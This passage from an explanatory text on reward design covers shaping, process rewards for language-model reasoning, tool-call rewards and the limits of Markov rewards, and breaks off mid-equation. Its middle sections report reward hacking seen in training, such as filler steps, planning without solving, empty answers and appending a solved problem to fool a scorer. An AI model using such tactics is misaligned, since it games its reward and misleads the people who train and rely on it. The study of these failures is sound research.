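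The effect of shaping depends on which rewards the designer counts as the base reward. Knox's car earns 1 for each of four steps of progress and loses 1 when it crashes on the fifth, for a return of 3. If the progress points belong to the base reward, shaping leaves the crash 3 points above staying parked. The designer could instead remove them from the base reward and reward progress through shaping, with a potential equal to the number of steps completed and 0 after a crash. The car would still earn 1 on each of the first four steps, but on the fifth it would lose those 4 points as well as the 1-point crash penalty, for a return of −1. The crash would then rank below staying parked, however long the drive.

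The same change would cancel the progress points of a car that arrives safely, so the base reward also needs a term for arrival. DeepMind (2020) describes the boat race as a case of shaping rewards that were not potential-based. If the boat earned points only by hitting targets, converting them to potential-based shaping would give every run the same return, and the agent would need a base reward for finishing to have a reason to race. The conversion would also have to lower the potential whenever a target reappeared, so that hitting it again earned nothing overall.

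Some rewards that an agent can collect repeatedly are intended. A football team wants its robot to score again after the first goal, so goals belong in the base reward. Touching the ball is useful only as a step towards scoring. A potential of 1 while the robot has the ball and 0 otherwise would encourage it to win the ball. Without discounting, the robot would earn nothing extra by losing the ball and regaining it.

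Designers can make this division explicit by keeping the base reward and the shaping reward in separate functions. The algorithm trains on their sum, while the designer evaluates policies and checks rankings with the base reward alone. Many of the driving papers that Knox and colleagues surveyed did not separate the two rewards. For the bicycle, the combined return would have risen as the agent got better at riding in circles, while a separate count of how often it reached the target would have stayed at zero.

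## Summed scores for reasoning steps in language models

When a language model solves a maths problem, the natural base reward is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Because this reward is sparse, researchers have tried adding a process reward, which scores each reasoning step. If training simply adds up these scores, the model can increase its total reward by writing more steps.

### How process rewards enter training

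The language model is the policy. Its state is the problem and the text so far, and its action is the next token (a word or part of one). *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) explains that a reward can arrive at the end of the response, at the end of each reasoning step or at every token. With step rewards, the return is the sum of the step scores, and the model decides how many steps to write.

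The scores come from a second model, the process reward model, or scorer for short. It reads the problem and the steps so far, and rates the latest step. Training a scorer takes many labelled steps. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) reports that the most widely used set, PRM800K, has 800,000 human labels but covers only 12,000 problems. Other researchers automate the labelling. Gao, Xu and colleagues (*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, 2024) had a language model complete each partial solution eight times, and labelled the latest step correct if any attempt reached the right answer.

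*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes labels for whether a step is correct from labels for how likely it is to lead to the right answer. Neither kind measures whether the step was needed. For example, "Note that 7 = 7" is correct and leaves the answer as easy to reach as before, so a scorer that predicted either label perfectly could still rate it highly.

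### A longer wrong solution with a higher total

Suppose a scorer gives 0.3 to each harmless step and −1 to each wrong one. A solution with ten harmless steps and one wrong step has a return of

10 × 0.3 − 1 = 2

while a correct solution in four steps has a return of 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. The sum ranks the wrong solution higher, just as it ranked a long drive with a crash above a parked car. The two solutions tie at just over seven harmless steps. A further reward of 5 for a right answer would raise that number to 24, which a model can still exceed. The minimum score ranks the solutions the other way, at −1 for the wrong one and 0.3 for the correct one.

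Gao and colleagues observed this kind of padding in training. They gave Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, a reward of 5 for a right answer plus the sum of its step scores. Each score was between 0 and 1, so every extra step raised the return. One response, to a question about the tenth term of a sequence, starts with sensible steps that score above 0.9 and ends with steps that contain only an emoji or a single word, such as "nothing". The filler steps shown score only 0.12 to 0.20 each, but the response has a total return of 146.42, so it must have at least 142 steps. At those scores, 25 to 42 filler steps add as much to the return as a right answer.

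On MATH, a set of competition problems, the model's accuracy was 24.9% before this training. Training on final answers alone raised it to 30.6%. With the step scores added, accuracy was 11.2% after one pass through the training problems, and Gao and colleagues report that performance got worse in later passes.

### Replacing the sum with the minimum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, noticed that when researchers use process rewards to choose the best of several finished solutions at test time, they typically rate each solution by its lowest-scoring step, but in training they add up the step scores. Cheng and colleagues proposed using the minimum in training too.

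Let w be the worst step in a response of n steps. The return from step t onwards is then

G_t = min(r_t, …, r_n) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

The steps up to the worst one all receive its score, because they led to it. Later steps get neither credit nor blame.

Most training programs are built to add rewards, so Cheng and colleagues kept the addition and changed the scores:

r*_i = r_i · exp(−r_i/T) / Σ exp(−r_j/T)

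The sum in the denominator runs over every step j of the response, and T is a small positive number called the temperature. The weights add up to 1, and the lowest score gets the largest weight. As T approaches 0, the weighted score of the worst step approaches its original score and the others approach 0, so their sum approaches the minimum score. At T = 0.1, the value used in the main experiments, the two solutions above have returns of −1.00 and 0.30. Each weight depends on all the steps, so the program can calculate it only once the response is complete.

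Cheng and colleagues show the difference on a response from training that has three planning steps followed by six solving steps. Negative scores mark the wrong steps. If we ignore some adjustments, training makes a step more likely when its return is positive and less likely when its return is negative. The transformed returns use T = 1.

| Step | Score | Return from this step, summed | Return from this step, transformed |
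|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 (solving) | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 (solving) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 (solving) | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 (solving) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 (solving) | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 (solving) | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Training on the plain sum encourages the planning and discourages every solving step, including the correct ones. Training on the transformed scores discourages the whole response, most of all step 5, where the first error occurs.

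### What happened in training

Cheng and colleagues trained their own scorer on PRM800K, starting from the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B and replacing its last layer with one that outputs a score. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a solution, it reached an F1 score of 57.5 out of 100. This beat the previous best of 56.5 among the open scorers they list, but the scorer still missed many errors.

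They then trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 problems. One version used only verified rewards (1 if the final answer matched the known one), another used only step scores, and a third used step scores for every problem plus verified rewards for a tenth of them. Where step scores were used, the training took their minimum instead of their sum. The table gives average accuracy over five maths tests.

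| Base model | Before training | Verified rewards | Step scores | Step scores and 10% verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with the plain sum, training collapsed at update 25, with or without verified rewards. By update 80, average accuracy had fallen to around 30%, below that of the untrained model. Runs that used the minimum instead stayed stable for all 200 updates. They also needed about 30% as many updates as training on verified rewards to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500, one of the tests. Computing time fell by less, because each update also has to run the scorer.

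The best model's 53.3% average depends heavily on one test, AMC23. It scored 82.5% there, compared with 60.0% for the model trained on verified rewards, a gap of nine problems out of 40. On the other four tests, the two models average 46.0% and 45.3%. The evidence for mixing the rewards is stronger on the other two base models, where the mixture stays more than three points ahead without AMC23. All these figures come from the best version of each model saved during training, so they don't show any later decline.

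### Three ways the models failed

The model planned without solving the problem, as the table of nine steps would predict. When asked to evaluate a trigonometric expression, it wrote seven steps with headings about which identities to apply and never calculated anything. Summation explains this failure because planning steps score well, and their scores add to the total even if no solution follows.

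Another model wrote its whole solution as one step. Cheng and colleagues trace this to the baseline, an average that the algorithm subtracts so that it reinforces only responses that do better than usual. In the version that failed, the algorithm subtracted the average step score of other responses once for every step, which penalised solutions with more steps, as a fixed penalty per step would. Blank lines marked the start of new steps for scoring, so the model stopped writing them. Replacing summed scores with the minimum does not remove this penalty, because it comes from summing the baselines.

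In the remaining failure, the model answered "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The scorer's input is only the text up to the current step, so it cannot detect that no solution will follow, and it does not mark a polite phrase as an error. This failure happened with the minimum rather than the sum, so summation does not explain it. In one run, accuracy fell sharply at update 270 while the process reward rose. Cheng and colleagues saw the same breakdown in every experiment that relied on step scores alone.

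Scoring a solution by its lowest step score may encourage very short answers, since another step can lower the minimum but never raise it. Suppose a scorer wrongly marks down 5% of correct steps, independently of each other. A correct four-step solution then has an 81% chance of having no steps marked down, compared with 36% for a correct 20-step solution.

### Is the sum or the scorer to blame?

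Cheng and colleagues call summation the main cause of reward hacking with process rewards, in which the model raises its reward without getting better at the task. Their best evidence is that replacing the sum with the minimum, while keeping the same scorer and problems, delayed the breakdown from update 25 to update 270. In an artificial test that supports this claim, Gao and colleagues inserted meaningless or repeated steps into correct solutions. The summed return rose well above that of the original solution, while capped or difference-based versions of the same scores kept the return bounded.

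Errors in the scorer can cause the same kind of failure even when the model receives only one score. Rahman and colleagues trained a model with a single score for each whole solution. The model learned to append an unrelated problem that had already been solved, and the scorer gave full marks for that problem instead. Test accuracy fell almost to zero. Adding strict format rules stopped this behavior. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) compares training on single replies with training on whole conversations. The models learned some of the same tricks in both, such as stacking several questions in one message, although a single reply receives only one score.

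Liu and colleagues link severe reward hacking in this kind of training to noisy step scores, which may result from too few labelled steps. Pan and colleagues add that, as training continues, the model produces text less and less like the scorer's training data, so the scores become less reliable.

Padding can also raise a reward that doesn't sum step scores. Rahman and colleagues tested a design that based 40% of the reward on the share of steps marked correct and 60% on the final verdict. A solution with one wrong step out of four has a share of 75%. If the model splits the correct parts into 19 small steps, the share rises to 95% despite the error. The trained models broke simple operations into many steps, and this design performed worst of those compared. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model received process rewards for writing critiques similar to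 those of human reviewers. Late in training it repeated identical critiques, so its responses became very long and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The remedy was to instruct the scorer to look for repeated arguments.

Summed step rewards can also favor short answers instead of padded ones. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a process reward equal to the logarithm of the estimated probability that a step is correct. Logarithms of probabilities are never positive, so an extra step can't raise the return. If each good step has a probability of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, the four-step solution has a return of −0.42 and correctly ranks above the eleven-step solution, which has one wrong step and a return of −3.36. But an answer with a single step at 0.9 has a return of −0.11 and ranks above both.

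Summation is the more convincing explanation for the early collapse, because positive scores for useless steps add up to a large return, and even an accurate scorer can give such scores. Summation does not explain the empty answers or the appended problems. Cheng and colleagues claim in their subtitle that the minimum is all a process reward model needs, but their best results also needed verified rewards.

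Verified rewards have limits too. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process rewards in the mixture, training collapsed at update 365, four updates after long, repetitive responses began to pass the answer check. Giving such responses a reward of 0 instead of 1 helped little, because the model learned to repeat itself in different words, which the repetition detector missed.

### Capping scores and rewarding differences

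Gao and colleagues kept the sum but changed what goes into it. Their cap subtracts a threshold η (eta) from each score and replaces any positive result with 0:

r′ = min(r − η, 0)

With η = 0.3, the harmless steps in the earlier example all receive 0 and the wrong step receives −1.3. The correct solution then has a return of 0, and the wrong one has a return of −1.3 however many harmless steps it contains. Filler steps that score below the threshold lower the return.

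The paper's other method rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. It drops the final step's score because the reward for the answer already covers that step. When the rewards are summed, the intermediate scores cancel, as in potential-based shaping, but the first score remains instead of the last. The return from any step before the final one is therefore that step's score plus the reward for the final answer, so adding filler steps later doesn't increase it. The table shows accuracy on MATH for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct.

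| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% |
| Final answer alone | 30.6% |
| Final answer and summed scores | 11.2% |
| Final answer and capped scores | 30.3% |
| Final answer and differences | 30.7% |
| Final answer, capped scores and differences | 31.4% |

Both changes prevented the collapse, but even together they gained less than one point over rewarding the final answer alone. Standardising the scores instead only delayed the damage: accuracy was 29.7% after two passes through the problems and 12.4% after five. Subtracting a fixed amount per step was also unreliable, since some padded solutions in the artificial tests still scored higher than the originals.

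### Marking only the wrong steps

*CAPO* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives no extra credit for correct steps. It uses a large general-purpose language model to list the wrong steps in each response several times, then combines the lists by voting. Every token in a response receives 2 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and tokens in wrong steps lose 1. A token in a wrong step therefore still gets 1 if the answer is right, which is more than the 0 for a token in a correct step of a response with a wrong answer.

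The algorithm compares each token's reward with the average over a batch of responses instead of adding the rewards along the response, so a longer response doesn't accumulate a larger total. With the best voting rule for each of four models, accuracy on maths tests averaged 1.7 to 3.6 points higher than with rewards for the final answer alone.

Even this method can encourage padding. When Xie and colleagues set the penalty too high, the model learned to write long sequences of simple, correct steps. Responses grew longer and the average reward per token rose, but accuracy fell. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, raising the penalty from 1 to 5 reduced average accuracy on three maths tests from 30.2% to 26.2%. A token that avoids the penalty scores above average when other tokens are penalised, so easy steps can still be rewarded.

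### Rewarding the final answer alone

A model rewarded only for its final answer gains nothing by padding its reasoning, but it also has no incentive to reason well if it can reach the answer another way. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model rewarded for correctly labelling content as true or false. Its explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some had almost no content.

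Step judgements can still help if the training program never adds them up. In their most successful comparison with verified rewards, Rahman and colleagues had the scorer write out its reasoning about each step and then give one verdict on the whole solution. The resulting model averaged 47.4% on six maths tests, compared with 43.9% for a model trained on verified answers, although the scorer had no access to the answers.

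Another option is to let the final answer override the step scores. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) does this for a calculus problem whose answer is 117. The right answer earns 1, a known near miss of 118 earns 0.6, and only other answers receive a process score. The scorer also deducts 0.3 from a response that repeats steps without reaching the right answer, because models often repeat early steps that are known to earn partial credit. If the process score stays below 1, partial credit cannot outrank a right answer in a properly formatted response.

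### Rewards per turn and per tool call

Language models increasingly work as agents that call tools, such as a search engine or a booking system, over many turns. Rewarding each useful call encourages the same padding with extra calls. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) trained agents on Tau-Bench, where an agent handles a simulated customer's requests to an airline. The agent succeeds if the database ends in the right state.

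In one design, a required action earned 1 and a call that only looked something up earned 0.3, so four lookups earned more than one required action, although repeating the same call lost 0.2. The larger of the two models tested succeeded on 54% of test runs after this training, compared with 58% before it and 68% after training on the outcome alone.

The training algorithm combined each turn's reward with the outcome of the whole run, and in failed runs the outcome outweighed the small bonus for a lookup. On average, training therefore discouraged lookups, including ones the agent needed. As far as the published analysis shows, the agents did not fail by padding. The discouraged lookups were also a minor factor by the researchers' estimate, which attributes only 5% of the gap to rewards that pushed in the wrong direction and 70% to a lower learning rate. The experiment is weak evidence about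 per-turn rewards in general.

Modecrua and colleagues then checked which calls distinguished successful runs from failed ones. Lookups were equally common in both, so the team set the reward for lookups to 0. With this and other corrections, the agent succeeded in 69.5% of the 200 test runs, three runs (1.5 points) more than with training on the outcome alone. In the one task they describe in detail, the trained agent needed 28 turns, half as many as before training.

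Other work from 2026 describes agents that take steps only to satisfy a procedure or a scorer. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) includes agents that call a search tool because the procedure requires it, then guess the answer without using the results. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes a coding agent that must show repeated attempts to fix a fault and can satisfy the scorer by running the same test command several times. The proposed safeguard scores each tool call −1 if it matches one of a list of suspect patterns, such as consecutive repeats, and 0 otherwise. The total from this score can therefore never be positive, however many calls the agent makes.

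None of these sources measures how much extra work per-turn rewards cause. According to *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), researchers still judge such agents largely by whether they complete the task. An agent that completes the task with twice as many calls as it needs gets full credit on that measure, so researchers would detect padding only if they also counted the calls per completed task.

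## Preferences that no sum of per-step rewards can express

Most of the faults described so far come from badly chosen reward values. A designer can correct them with a larger penalty, a reward for arriving or a shaping reward that cancels out, and still train the agent on a sum of per-step rewards. For some preferences, though, no choice of values makes the sum rank trajectories and gambles correctly.

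### No amount of progress justifies a crash

Many people would describe safety as an absolute priority: no amount of progress justifies a crash. The break-even length already rules out a finite penalty C that expresses this for undiscounted drives of any length. But if a drive has at most H steps and each step earns at most r, any penalty

C > r·H

puts every drive that ends in a crash below staying parked. For a ten-minute drive at ten steps a second, with r = 1, C has to exceed 6,000.

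This bound covers only crashes that are certain to happen. Suppose C is 6,001 and the car either completes the drive, for a return of 6,000, or crashes halfway, for 3,000 − 6,001 = −3,001. Driving and staying parked rank equally when the chance of completing the drive is 3,001/9,001, or about one third, so driving ranks higher even if the car crashes on nearly two trips in three. An extra second of progress adds 10 points, and crashing instead of completing the drive loses 9,001, so the extra second offsets an added crash risk of about 1 in 900.

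A larger penalty C lowers the crash risk below which driving ranks above parking, but never to zero. Suppose a crash can happen only at the very end of the drive, with probability ε. The expected return from driving is then r·H − ε·C, so driving ranks above parking whenever ε is below r·H/C. That threshold is 1 in 1,000 for a penalty of 6 million and 1 in a million for a penalty of 6 billion.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) states absolute priority as an axiom called Safety First, which ranks any gamble with a chance of the unsafe outcome below every gamble without one. This contradicts Continuity, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions. Continuity requires that if an outcome ranks between a better and a worse one, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as it. Under Safety First, a drive ranks above parking if it has no chance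 of a crash and below parking if it has any, so no crash probability makes the two equally good.

Expressing it takes two numbers. A crash scores (−1, 0) and a safe outcome scores (0, u), where u measures everything else the person cares about. The average of the first number is minus the probability of a crash. It decides every comparison except a tie, which the second number settles. (Some algorithms train agents on aims ranked in this way.)

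Shakerinava and colleagues add that a single reward may be enough in a known, fixed environment. A finite environment has a finite number of deterministic policies, so there is a smallest non-zero gap, δ, between their crash probabilities. Any penalty above r·H/δ ranks the safer of two such policies first. If δ is one in a billion, the penalty for the ten-minute drive has to exceed 6 trillion.

### Does anyone want absolute priority?

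A car in a garage has almost no chance of crashing. If avoiding crashes had absolute priority, no trip that raised that chance would be worth making, whether to work or to a hospital. If the car had to make the trip anyway, it would accept any delay for any reduction in risk. For example, it would choose a five-hour route with a 1 in 100,001 chance of a crash over a ten-minute route with a 1 in 100,000 chance.

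Neither people who drive to work nor governments that use a value of a statistical life follow this rule. People who call safety an absolute priority may mean something narrower, that no one should knowingly crash to arrive sooner. The bound C > r·H expresses that preference. For the risk on an ordinary trip, the designer has to decide how much is acceptable and set the penalty accordingly. If one crash in 50,000 ten-minute trips is acceptable, and crashes happen halfway through the trip on average, C is a finite weight of about 300 million, or 50,000 times the bound.

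Shakerinava and colleagues concede that strict priority suits only aims that cannot be traded off, and that such cases may be less common in practice. They suggest that strict priority could be used to keep an AI system inside a restricted computing environment. The garage problem seems to recur there, because a system is least likely to escape when it is switched off.

### Tasks that depend on what came before

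Some preferences are out of reach even when nothing is left to chance. A Markov reward function, the usual kind, depends only on the latest step. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who can convey a task to an agent, Bob, only through such rewards. They consider three forms the task might take:

- a set of acceptable policies, which should all rank above every other policy
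- an ordering of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked
- an ordering of trajectories of a fixed length, for instance one that prefers reaching the goal within thirty steps to reaching a halfway point within twenty

For each form, they prove that there are tasks no Markov reward function can express.

One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose a different action in each state. Imagine a robot that waters one plant in the morning and one in the evening. A fern and a rose both need water every day, and the robot's state records only the time of day. Let m be the reward for watering a plant in the morning and e the reward in the evening, with any discount already included. The four policies have these returns:

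| Policy | Return | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Fern, then rose | m(fern) + e(rose) | Yes |
| Rose, then fern | m(rose) + e(fern) | Yes |
| Fern twice | m(fern) + e(fern) | No |
| Rose twice | m(rose) + e(rose) | No |

The two acceptable returns add up to the same total as the two unacceptable ones, because each total is the sum of the same four rewards. The acceptable policies therefore cannot both rank above the unacceptable ones, whatever rewards the designer picks.

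Abel and colleagues also give a procedure that decides whether a suitable reward function exists. A policy's return is a sum of unknown rewards, each multiplied by the discounted number of times the policy is expected to collect it, so comparing two policies gives a linear inequality in the rewards. The procedure compares the acceptable policies with every other policy that differs from one of them in a single action. It requires the acceptable policies to have equal returns, V, and the others to have returns of at most V − ε, and it finds the rewards that maximize the margin ε. If the largest ε is positive, those rewards express the task; otherwise, no Markov reward function does. For the plants, adding the two inequalities gives 2V ≤ 2V − 2ε, so ε cannot be positive.

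Whether per-step rewards can express a preference can depend on whether the acceptable policies must have equal returns. Suppose the owner would accept anything except watering the rose twice. If the other three policies must tie, watering the fern and watering the rose must earn the same reward at any given time of day, so watering the rose twice ties with them too. If the acceptable policies only have to beat the unacceptable one, a reward of 1 for watering the fern and 0 for watering the rose works, with returns of 2, 1, 1 and 0.

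Abel and colleagues estimated how common inexpressible tasks are by drawing sets of acceptable policies at random in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the 200 sets they drew had no Markov reward function that expressed them. Such sets were more common when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Designers do not usually have random sets of policies in mind, so the experiment does not show how often the problem arises in practice.

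In another experiment, a suitable reward function existed, but it was not the usual one. The agent had to cross a small grid with a fire in one cell, and 35% of its moves slipped sideways. Only two policies were acceptable, both so cautious that an agent next to the fire would move at right angles to its route and rely on a slip to carry it forward. The usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire made slightly different policies optimal. The procedure found a Markov reward function that made the two cautious policies optimal.

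The procedure runs in polynomial time, but it requires a complete model of a finite environment. Even if a task can be expressed in each of two environments, there may be no single reward function that expresses it in both. A designer who does not know which environment the agent will face may therefore have no correct reward function to choose.

### The axiom behind the sum

Bowling and colleagues point out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, which guarantee a score u for whole histories, already allow a sum over steps, in a trivial sense. Let the reward for each step be the change it makes to the score:

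reward = u(history including the step) − u(history before it)

These rewards add up to the final score, but each may depend on everything that has happened so far. A Markov reward needs a fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. It concerns what happens when the same step t comes before two different histories, A and B. In terms of scores, it requires

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)·[u(A) − u(B)]

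where t·A means step t followed by A. The extra step may weaken the preference between A and B by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, but the factor has to be the same for every A and B. With γ(t) = 1, a person who faces A or B with equal probability must not care which of the two begins with the extra step.

This is the axiom that licenses summation over time. If B is the empty history, with a score of 0, the equation becomes

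u(t·A) = u(t) + γ(t)·u(A)

The score is now a reward for the first step plus the discounted score of the rest. Splitting A in the same way, step by step, gives the return. The factor γ(t) may vary from step to step; if it is constant, it is the usual discount factor. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward function can express a preference if and only if the preference meets all five conditions.

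The plant owner's preferences violate the fifth condition. In the evening, the owner wants the robot to water whichever plant, the fern or the rose, it did not water in the morning. The evening preference therefore reverses depending on which plant the robot watered first. Multiplying by a factor that is never negative cannot reverse a preference, so no γ(t) fits both cases.

Judging a mathematical solution by its worst step, as Cheng and colleagues do, also violates the condition. Suppose the lowest step score is 0.3 in solution A and 0.9 in solution B. Adding a step that scores 0.5 to the start of both leaves A's lowest score at 0.3 but lowers B's to 0.5, so the difference shrinks from 0.6 to 0.2. If A's lowest score had been 0.6, the same step would have made the two lowest scores equal.

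### Recording the history in the state

The main reply to these results is that the state contained too little information. If the robot's state records which plants have had water today, a reward of 1 for watering a dry plant is Markov and ranks the four policies correctly. Abel, Dabney and colleagues suggest in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* that their procedure could be used to detect when a state description omits something the task needs.

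| Preference | What the state records | Reward, without discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Water both plants | Which plants have had water today | 1 for watering a dry plant |
| Judge a solution by its worst step | The lowest score so far | The first step's score, then minus any fall in the lowest score |
| Find equipment, dig up ore and sell it | Whether the agent has equipment, and which ore it carries | 1 for selling gold, 1.1 for selling platinum |

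The mining task comes from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025). A reward machine is a small diagram of memory states, with rules for moving between them and a reward for each move. In the mining task's machine, finding equipment leads to a new memory state, finding gold or platinum leads to another, and reaching the market gives a reward. *RM-VLM* (2026) describes the memory states as a summary of the task's history. If the agent observes both the machine's state and the environment's, the reward is Markov, so standard learning algorithms still work.

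Adding a record of past events to the state gives the agent a larger problem to learn. Recording which of two plants have had water multiplies the number of states by at most four. Recording the complete history adds far more, because 100 states and 4 actions allow up to 400 different steps and about 10 trillion sequences of five steps. An agent that treated each sequence as a separate state would almost never see the same one twice. Bowling and colleagues warn that a limited agent, or a limited outside observer, may be unable to compute a reward that depends on the complete history. The designer therefore has to know which few facts matter, and the system has to detect them reliably.

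Recent theory suggests that a short summary of the past is often enough to represent such preferences. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) keeps the physical state unchanged and adds a separate memory for whatever the preferences depend on. In many of its examples, this memory has only a few dimensions.

A language model's state contains the whole text so far, so *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) shows that any score for a complete response equals a sum of per-step rewards. Each reward is the score of the text so far minus the score of the text one step earlier. Gao and colleagues' experiment therefore produced padded solutions because it added up the wrong step scores, not because a sum is unable to rank solutions properly.

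### Aims with different discount factors

Combining aims can create a need for memory even if each aim on its own has a Markov reward. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of someone who chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5 per day of delay. A day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted sums gives these values:

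| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work every day | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the same calculation gives the same answer, so the person plays again and ends up with the worst plan in the table. To follow the best plan, the person has to remember having already played.

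Pitis proves that the difficulty is general, because no Markov combination of aims with different discount factors can meet three requirements. The combined preference must satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, be indifferent between two options whenever every aim is, and be consistent over time, so that today's ranking of tomorrow's actions matches tomorrow's ranking. Under the first two requirements, the combined value must be a weighted sum of the aims' values. One step later, each aim's value has shrunk by its own discount factor, while the combined value has shrunk by a single factor. Fixed weights therefore keep the rankings consistent only if all these factors are equal.

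The remedy is for the agent to multiply each aim's weight by that aim's discount factor after each step, so the state needs one extra number per aim. In the example, both weights start at 1, and after a day they are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Playing for another day and then working is now worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, while starting work at once is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the person works as planned.

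An agent built this way always acts on the preferences of its first day, even if the people it serves change their minds. Pitis therefore proposes a version that gradually forgets the old weights. In his test, the person comes to value an occasional day of play. When the agent kept 98% of the accumulated weights at each step, it played once, worked for 50 days and then played every tenth day. Judged by the first day's preferences, this plan was worth 3.198, and the maximum was 3.200.

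Knox's advice to leave episodic tasks undiscounted avoids the problem, because every aim then has a discount factor of 1 and an ordinary weighted sum is consistent. The problem remains for systems that run indefinitely or serve several people, such as a household robot whose two owners differ in how much they care about next year.

### What a longer memory cannot repair

Recording the history helps with preferences that violate only the fifth condition, but not with absolute priority, which violates Continuity, or with a limit on the crash rate. Bowling and colleagues show that such limits can violate both Continuity and Independence, the condition that mixing each of two options with the same third option never changes which of the two is better.

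Suppose a passenger wants as much progress as possible with a crash on at most 1% of days. One policy makes 5 units of progress a day and never crashes, while another makes 10 units but crashes on 2% of days. The safe policy is better because the other exceeds the crash limit. Now suppose a coin flip decides each morning whether the car drives or stays parked. The crash rates fall to 0% and 1%, both within the limit, so the riskier policy is better, averaging 5 units a day against 2.5. No score for trajectories could reverse its ranking of the policies this way, even if it depended on the whole history.

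A dislike of uncertainty is harder to classify. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses to receive 0 or 1. Suppose a policy's score is its mean return minus three times the variance. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, for a score of 1.5 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, for a score of 1. This second policy has to remember the first reward, so Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to the fifth condition and solve it by adding information to the state.

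Their solution can recover the best policy in this environment, but it does not reproduce the person's ranking of gambles. A certain 1 scores higher than an even chance of 1 or 2. If each option has a 50% chance of being replaced by a certain 2, the scores become 0.75 and about 1.19, respectively. The order reverses, which violates Independence. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, also identify Independence as the condition that excludes risk-sensitive aims.

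They also question the requirement that a person can compare any two options. Some philosophers hold that values such as happiness and justice have no common measure. A reward function still ranks any two options, because either their returns are equal or one is higher.

Designers can state goals in other ways. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 of them. In the paper, one method is at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can.

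No practical method comes out on top. Subramani and colleagues prove that each of these five can express a task that the other four cannot:

- reward machines
- linear temporal logic, which scores a policy by the probability that a statement built from words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" is true of its trajectory
- the long-run average reward per step, which ignores any finite stretch at the start
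- regularised objectives, which add a term for the policy's own action probabilities
- non-linear functions of expected returns

A few of the 17 methods can express everything the methods below them can, such as arbitrary rankings of policies, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of these few is practical to optimise in general. Ease of computation also helps explain why summed rewards remain the standard. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) observes that much of the history of rewards has less to do with how many goals they can express than with the computations they make possible. For example, the step-by-step equation that follows from the fifth condition lets an algorithm estimate a long return from one reward and an estimate of the return from the next state.

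## Constraints, priorities and other alternatives to one weighted sum

A designer may know how many crashes are acceptable without knowing which penalty would produce that number. Constrained reinforcement learning lets the designer set the number directly. The crash penalty moves out of the reward function into a separate cost, and training looks for the policy that solves

maximise J_r(π), subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

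Here J_r is the expected sum of rewards, J_c is the expected sum of costs and d is the budget. If each crash costs 1 and everything else costs 0, J_c is the expected number of crashes per trip.

### A budget for crashes

Suppose a car can follow either of two policies. The fast one earns 100 points of progress per trip and crashes 0.05 times, while the careful one earns 80 points and crashes 0.01 times. With a crash penalty C in an ordinary reward function, they tie when

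100 − 0.05·C = 80 − 0.01·C

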